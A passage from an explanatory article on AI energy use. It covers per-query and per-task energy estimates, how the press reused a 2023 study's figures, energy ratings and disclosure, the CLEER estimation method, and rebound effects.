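| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |

The figure for a short chat answer has the best support. Five separate estimates for ChatGPT, Gemini or similar large services fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The lowest is Google's measurement of 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps. That figure includes the energy used by idle machines, and counting only the active AI chips lowers it to 0.10 Wh. OpenAI's chief executive gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query but did not explain the method. A widely cited estimate from 2023 was higher, at about 3 Wh.

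There is less evidence for the more demanding tasks. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from one modelling study, and the coding-agent figure comes from one analyst's usage logs.

In Bahi's table, a chat answer uses about 150 times as much energy as a text classification, but this ratio is not independent support for the 2023 findings because the classification figure is the 2023 study's own 0.002 Wh multiplied by 1.13. That figure comes from unbatched runs that probably included seven idle GPUs, while the chat figure is for busy commercial services.

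The tasks also differ, since one produces a label and the other a few hundred words. When BLOOMz-7B labelled the sentiment of a review in 2023, it used about 0.034 Wh, a tenth of the chat figure. The 150-fold ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much energy someone would save by replacing a chatbot with a classifier for the same labelling task.

### Counting completed tasks

In *When Is Smaller Greener?*, Siraj and Barbati (2026) consider agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and act over many steps. They argue that comparisons should count the energy per completed task, because failed attempts use energy too.

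In their basic model, each step succeeds with probability *p*, one failed step spoils the whole attempt, and the agent repeats the task until it succeeds. A task with *L* steps then succeeds with probability *p*^*L* and takes 1/*p*^*L* attempts on average. If each step uses energy *r*, the energy per completed task is

*E* = *r* × *L* / *p*^*L*

Suppose a small model gets 95% of steps right, a large one gets 99% right, and the small one uses a tenth of the energy per step. In a 20-step task, the small model succeeds 36% of the time (0.95^20) and needs about 2.8 attempts. The large one succeeds 82% of the time and needs about 1.2. The small model still uses less energy, but its advantage has fallen from a factor of 10 to about 4. The two models break even at

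*L* = ln(10) / ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 56 steps

The large model uses less energy on longer tasks. At 60 steps, the small model needs about 22 attempts and the large one fewer than two.

Siraj and Barbati tested this with 15 open models on two artificial tasks. In one, an agent kept the running total of a customer's order. At 20 steps, a 3-billion-parameter model used 0.39 kilojoules (kJ) per completed task, about a tenth of the 4.2 kJ used by a 27-billion-parameter model. At 100 steps, a 1.7-billion-parameter model used 39 kJ, almost four times as much as an 8-billion-parameter one. In the other, harder task, the agent had to choose the right software command at each step. The 27-billion-parameter model used the least energy on this task beyond about 50 to 60 steps.

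This was a small pilot, with 15 runs per model and task on one consumer graphics card. Siraj and Barbati also checked their predicted crossover points against the same runs they had used to make the predictions. However, their reasoning does not depend on the exact numbers, and it is a serious objection to any general rule that smaller models save energy.

This objection is much weaker against the 2023 result on classification, because labelling a review takes one step. With *L* = 1, the formula divides the energy by the accuracy. Flan-T5-xl used 8.3 times as much energy as multilingual BERT on sentiment. Their accuracies on SST-2 were 0.96 and 0.75 respectively, so Flan-T5-xl still used about 6.5 times as much energy per correct answer. Also, Siraj and Barbati's models were all general-purpose, so the pilot tests the effect of size, not specialization.

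Lowering numerical precision can also reduce energy per token but increase energy per task. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (Abkin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the same models on 29 agent tasks. The 4-bit versions used 6 to 16% less energy per token on average. But on one database query, the 4-bit version used 14% less energy per token, wrote 59% more tokens and used 29% more energy in total. In the worst case, the 4-bit version used 3.5 times as much energy per completed task as the 8-bit version.

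Simple stand-ins for energy use can mislead too. Yang and Armour compared the energy use of 86 open models with the number of parameters each uses per token. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, was only 0.28 to 0.52. The number of tokens generated had a stronger correlation with energy use, at 0.70 to 0.79, but ranking models by it still put 18 to 24% of pairs in the wrong order. Two Gemma models that generated almost the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in energy use.

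Choosing well among general-purpose models can save as much energy as switching to a specialized one did in 2023. In Yang and Armour's tests, Granite 4.2 30B with reasoning on scored 77.6 and used an average of 1,307 Wh per benchmark run. Gemma 4 26B without reasoning scored 79.5 and used 49 Wh.

### When is a small model worth building?

If a small model does the job well enough, the number of queries it must answer to repay the energy used to build it is

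queries needed = energy to build it ÷ energy saved per query

For the 2023 sentiment models, the task-specific model had to answer about 32,000 queries to save each kilowatt-hour used in fine-tuning. If better serving cut both models' energy use to a quarter, the saving per query would also fall to a quarter, and the number of queries needed would rise to about 130,000.

The energy a small model saves depends heavily on which model it replaces. In Zschache and Hartwig's test, the best classifier used about 0.26 Wh less per comment than Qwen 2.5 72B. At that rate, it would have to process about 3,900 comments to save one kilowatt-hour, the equivalent of a kilowatt-hour of training, or about 35,000 if it replaced Qwen 2.5 7B.

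Passing difficult cases to a large model also reduces the energy saving. If a fifth of reviews were passed from multilingual BERT to BLOOMz-7B, the saving would fall from 0.031 to about 0.025 Wh per review, and it would take about 41,000 reviews to save one kilowatt-hour.

The rule also has to account for idle time. A dedicated machine that draws 50 W while waiting for requests uses 1.2 kWh a day. At 0.031 Wh saved per query, it would need to handle about 39,000 queries a day just to offset that. A company with far fewer reviews would use less energy by running the classifier on a machine that is already on.

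## How has the study been used in arguments about sustainable AI?

Journalists took two claims from the 2023 study: that making one AI image uses as much energy as charging a phone, and that generative AI uses about 33 times as much energy as software built for one task. The first was roughly true of the least efficient model, given the figure then used for charging a phone, and the second probably comes from a single dataset. The study contains no measurement to support a third claim, that generative AI uses 30 times as much energy as a search engine. Researchers have used the same results more carefully, to argue for using the smallest model that does the job, publishing its energy use, and labeling models by efficiency.

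### One image, one phone charge

Stable Diffusion XL, the least efficient image generator in the study, used 11.49 Wh per image. When Luccioni and colleagues first posted the paper, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that charging a smartphone took 12 Wh, so one image used 96% of a charge. The agency raised its estimate to 22 Wh in January 2024, and the revised paper gives about half a charge.

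| Image generators in the study | Wh per image | Share of a 12 Wh charge | Share of a 22 Wh charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least efficient model | 11.49 | 96% | 52% |
| Mean of all eight | 2.91 | 24% | 13% |
| Median | 1.35 | 11% | 6% |

Gizmodo's *Generating AI Images Uses as Much Energy as Charging Your Phone* named Midjourney and DALL-E in its opening lines, though it explained further down that the study included neither. By June 2024, Scientific American's *What Do Google’s AI Answers Cost the Environment?* gave the corrected figure of two images per phone charge. That September, the news agency AFP still reported that one high-definition image used a full charge, in a story that NDTV and Dawn ran.

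Many images take even less than half a smartphone charge. The AI Energy Score benchmark later measured 1.64 Wh of GPU energy per image for Stable Diffusion XL, at a smaller image size, or about 7% of a 22 Wh charge. On his weblog, Simon Willison quotes a 2025 MIT Technology Review estimate of 2,282 joules (0.63 Wh, or 3% of a charge) for a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

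### "33 times more energy"

BBC News reported in 2024 that a generative AI system might use around 33 times as much energy as a machine running task-specific software, and Xataka On's *The Electrical Grid is Suffering* repeated the figure. It probably comes from the study's results for SciQ, a dataset of science questions, which also work out to a 33-fold gap, though in emissions. This is an inference, because Luccioni and colleagues do not state the ratio in the paper or confirm where the BBC's number came from.

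A similar number circulated for classifying film reviews. According to *Creating an image with AI* (Koop, 2023), the researchers told MIT Technology Review that a generative model used 30 times as much energy as a smaller model for this task. The pairs of models named in the paper give ratios of only 8 and 15. BLOOMz-7B emitted 4.67 g per 1,000 reviews, so a ratio of 30 would require a classifier that emitted about 0.16 g. That is plausible, since the eight classifiers averaged roughly 0.28 g and some were presumably well below that. If so, 30 is close to the largest ratio in the data rather than a typical one.

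The NHS library page *How can I use generative AI tools in a more sustainable way?* cites the 2023 study for the claim that training and fine-tuning a language model uses "up to 33 times" more energy. This is a mistake, because the study's comparison of general-purpose and task-specific models covers only inference.

### "30 times a search engine"

The search-engine claim seems to have begun as a comparison between generating text and extracting it. In June 2024, Scientific American reported an estimate by Luccioni's team that generating text takes about 30 times as much energy as extracting it from a source. The SciQ results again fit this comparison, because the general-purpose models wrote their answers while the task-specific models picked theirs out of a passage. Across the study, text generation used on average only about 16 times as much energy as extractive question answering.

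Three months later, AFP's story opened with Luccioni warning that generative AI uses 30 times as much energy as a traditional search engine. In her quoted words, she makes a narrower comparison between generating new information and extracting it, "like a search engine would do" to find a country's capital. The Daily Star then attributed the claim to "research" in the headline of *Generative AI uses 30 times more energy than search engines*.

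Luccioni and colleagues did not test a search engine. Picking an answer out of a paragraph is only part of a web search, which also has to find and rank the pages. The available figures for commercial services also don't support the claim that a chat answer uses 30 times as much energy as a search. Google put a search at 0.3 Wh in 2009, and 30 times that is 9 Wh, more than 20 times the recent estimates for a short chat answer. If a chat answer uses 0.34 Wh, a search would have to use about 0.011 Wh for the ratio to hold. Search may have become that efficient since 2009, but showing this would require a measurement.

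The older claim that a ChatGPT request uses ten times as much energy as a Google search has a separate origin. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, trace it to a 2023 remark by John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. A later estimate multiplied Google's 2009 energy figure by this ratio to get about 3 Wh, although Hennessy had been talking about cost rather than energy.

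*Misinformation by Omission* also reports that 53 of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use repeated the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison. Luccioni had helped to spread a version of the comparison herself in *The Environmental Impacts of AI* (Luccioni, Trevelin and Mitchell, 2024), which put the energy use of a ChatGPT query at 6 to 10 times that of a web search, citing 2.9 Wh and 0.3 Wh.

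### Small models, disclosure and labels

In a statement on possible adverse impacts, Luccioni and colleagues foresaw that people could use their results to argue for stopping AI research. They wrote that they wanted to help model developers and researchers make more informed choices. Luccioni, Trevelin and Mitchell drew on the study to recommend choosing task-specific models where possible, and called for rules requiring companies to disclose environmental impacts. In the AFP interview, Luccioni called the general approach "energy sobriety".

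In an August 2024 *Nature* article, the study's three authors and four colleagues proposed energy ratings for AI. *Light bulbs have energy ratings* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2024) argued that existing green policies offered a model. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* introduced the first ratings in February 2025. The AI Energy Score is a joint project of Hugging Face, Salesforce, the AI developer Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University, and adapted its methods from the 2023 study.

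According to the AI Energy Score documentation, the project tests models on ten tasks, with 1,000 inputs for each. It runs them on Nvidia H100 GPUs and rates them by GPU energy use, leaving out the CPU, memory and cooling. The models that use the most energy on a task get one star and those that use the least get five. The project plans to recalculate the stars about every six months, so a model can lose stars as competitors improve.

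The documentation describes the stars in two incompatible ways. It first divides the range of energy use into five equal bands, but then gives five stars to the 20% of models that use the least energy. The difference matters when one model uses far more energy than the rest. In extractive question answering, the examples in *Misinformation by Omission* range from 0.06 to 178 Wh per 1,000 queries. With equal bands, each about 36 Wh wide, a model that used 30 Wh would get five stars, the same as one that used 0.06 Wh.

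Stars for text generation are also hard to compare across model sizes. The project sorts these models into three classes by the hardware they need and awards stars within each class. Gemma 7B, which fits on a consumer graphics card, used 19 Wh per 1,000 queries, while Qwen 2.5 72B, which needs several cloud GPUs, used 1,870 Wh. Someone who looks only for five stars in the largest class could miss a smaller model that uses about one-hundredth of the energy. The leaderboard does show all three classes together, with the energy figures.

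Those figures are more useful than the stars for checking the 2023 finding. On text classification, a DistilBERT model trained on film reviews used 0.22 Wh of GPU energy per 1,000 queries. T5 11B, a Google model that handles many tasks as text generation, used 27.79 Wh, or 126 times as much. That is well above any ratio in the original paper, though T5 11B also has more than 150 times as many parameters as the DistilBERT model.

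Fortune (2025) reported that in the project's December 2025 results, reasoning models used on average 30 times as much energy as models without reasoning or with it turned off. An almost identical Bloomberg story from the day before, *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), gave the figure as 100 times. Both figures refer to the effect of longer reasoning and are unrelated to the earlier "30 times" claims.

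### UNESCO's experiments

In a 2025 report, UNESCO made a similar case for small models, using its own experiments. It reported energy savings of up to 90% from replacing a large general-purpose model with smaller specialized ones on repetitive tasks such as translation and summarization. That maximum is a tenfold difference, which falls within the range of the 2023 comparisons, but most replacements would presumably save less.

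UNESCO also tested ways to make the large model more efficient. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, cut energy use by up to 44% while keeping at least 97% of the original accuracy, according to the NHS page's summary. Also shortening prompts and answers from 300 words to 150 raised the saving to 75%.

The 75% and 90% savings overlap. If a large model uses 100 units of energy, the first set of changes reduces that to 25, while switching to a small model instead reduces it to 10. An organization that has already made the first changes would save 60% of the remaining energy by switching, or more if it can also make the small model more efficient.

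### Has the study influenced the law?

Some legislation resembles the proposals for disclosure, but that does not show that the study influenced it. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to share their known or estimated energy consumption. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act less than two weeks after the paper appeared, so the paper had little time to affect it. In the United States, members of Congress introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act in 2024, which would have commissioned a study and set up voluntary reporting. Luccioni, Trevelin and Mitchell describe both measures without crediting the 2023 study for either.

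*The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026), a survey of such laws, credits Strubell's 2019 paper on training with bringing the subject to the AI community's attention. The NHS library page cites the 2023 study, but for a claim about training that the study does not support.

### Estimating what companies do not disclose

Energy labels are of little use if the most popular models do not have them. Developers of closed models can run the AI Energy Score tests themselves and submit the logs, but few have been willing. Luccioni told the Energy Institute that pressure from customers, especially large companies, was the best remedy. The project offers customers sample contract clauses that require suppliers to provide a score or equivalent energy data.

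*Misinformation by Omission* found that direct disclosure of environmental data peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's notable models. In May 2025, models with no disclosure processed 84% of the text handled by the 20 most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many language models. OpenRouter's customers may differ from the general public. Most disclosures concern training, so the models that processed the other 16% may also lack figures for energy per query.

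Companies often cite competition to defend this secrecy. Luccioni and her co-authors reply that food companies also compete but still have to label their ingredients. Joshi argues in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact* that partial disclosure can also mislead, because a figure for a typical prompt can hide a small number of very energy-intensive ones. If 90 out of 100 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and the other ten are reasoning prompts that use 4.7 Wh each, the median is 0.24 Wh but the mean is 0.69 Wh, nearly three times as high.

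On 29 September 2026, Sustainable AI Group released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), a method for estimating the energy use of models that outsiders cannot measure. Luccioni co-founded the group after leaving Hugging Face, according to Trellis' *The computer scientist demystifying AI and sustainability*. The group developed the method with Etsy and other companies that needed to account for their own AI use.

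CLEER starts with open models. The group measured more than 20 of them, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 runs with varied hardware and batching. It then matches each closed model to the open models with the closest observed performance, and uses their measured power to estimate a range for the closed model's energy per token. Google runs Gemini on its own chips, so the group instead starts from Google's published energy figure and adjusts it for each Gemini model's observed performance.

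The group reports that energy use on the same task can differ by a factor of more than 30 depending on the model. Price is an imperfect guide to energy use, since the cheaper of two models had the higher estimated use in about one in five comparisons. A typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model.

These are still estimates. Models that look similar to outsiders can run on different numbers of chips or in different batch sizes. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* also assigns every model the same number of tokens, so its comparisons leave out the extra energy that longer answers use. Its default emissions figures assume gas-fired electricity at 640 g of carbon dioxide equivalent per kWh, more than twice the figure the 2023 paper gives for Oregon. Users can change this assumption, and the group says it will replace its estimates if companies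 publish reliable measurements.

### Does individual use matter?

Critics of this line of argument say worrying about individual queries is a distraction. Belshaw, in *Oh I’m using more energy*, quotes an essay that uses a deliberately high figure of 3 Wh per ChatGPT query and still describes the impact as small. The essay applies the same figure to AI images, and the reply printed beneath it repeats the old claim about charging a phone.

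Comparisons with household appliances support the critics on ordinary chat. Willison equates a response from Llama 3.1 405B, at 6,706 joules, with running a microwave for eight seconds. The energy for 100 short chat answers, at 0.34 Wh each, would run the same microwave for about two and a half minutes. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a paper in *Joule*, estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large, efficient services and argues that public estimates often don't account for how quickly efficiency is improving.

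The argument is weaker for agents. A coding task that uses 150 Wh takes as much energy as running that microwave for nearly 11 minutes, and a programmer may start many such tasks in a day. If a billion people each received one short chat answer a day, the average power demand would be about 14 megawatts, compared with about 6,250 megawatts if each gave an agent one coding task instead. CLEER also found no meaningful relationship between a frontier model's release date and its estimated energy use, which counts against the expectation that newer models will use less.

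Luccioni, Strubell and the researcher Kate Crawford raise another objection in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), arguing that making AI more efficient can increase its total energy use, a pattern known as Jevons' paradox. When each query becomes cheaper, people make more queries and companies add AI to more products. If energy per query falls by 80%, a fivefold increase in queries cancels the saving.

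The outcome depends on how strongly use responds to cost. Suppose the cost of a query falls in proportion to its energy use, *e*, and each 1% fall in cost raises the number of queries by about *k*%. Total energy use is then proportional to

*e*^(1 − *k*)

If energy per query falls to a quarter and *k* is 0.5, the number of queries doubles and total energy use halves. If *k* is 1.5, the number of queries rises eightfold and total energy use doubles. In practice, electricity is only part of the cost, and many people pay nothing per query. Lower energy use per query may therefore influence companies more than users, because companies decide whether to generate an answer before anyone asks for one. Google told Scientific American in 2024 that the machine costs of its AI search answers had fallen by 80% since their first trials. At the time, it was expanding the feature towards a billion people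 and offered no simple way to turn it off.

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford's case is mainly conceptual. They argue that business incentives, policy and social habits affect total energy use as much as technical efficiency does, and they call for research that combines environmental and economic analysis. They do not measure the size of the rebound effect for AI. Luccioni, Trevelin and Mitchell had described the effect as "still unclear" the year before. Growth in AI's total energy use is not enough to prove a rebound effect, because use might have grown almost as fast without the efficiency gains.

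The same objection applies to small models. A company that replaces BLOOMz-7B with multilingual BERT uses a fifteenth of the energy per review, but it saves no energy if the lower cost leads it to classify 15 times as many reviews.
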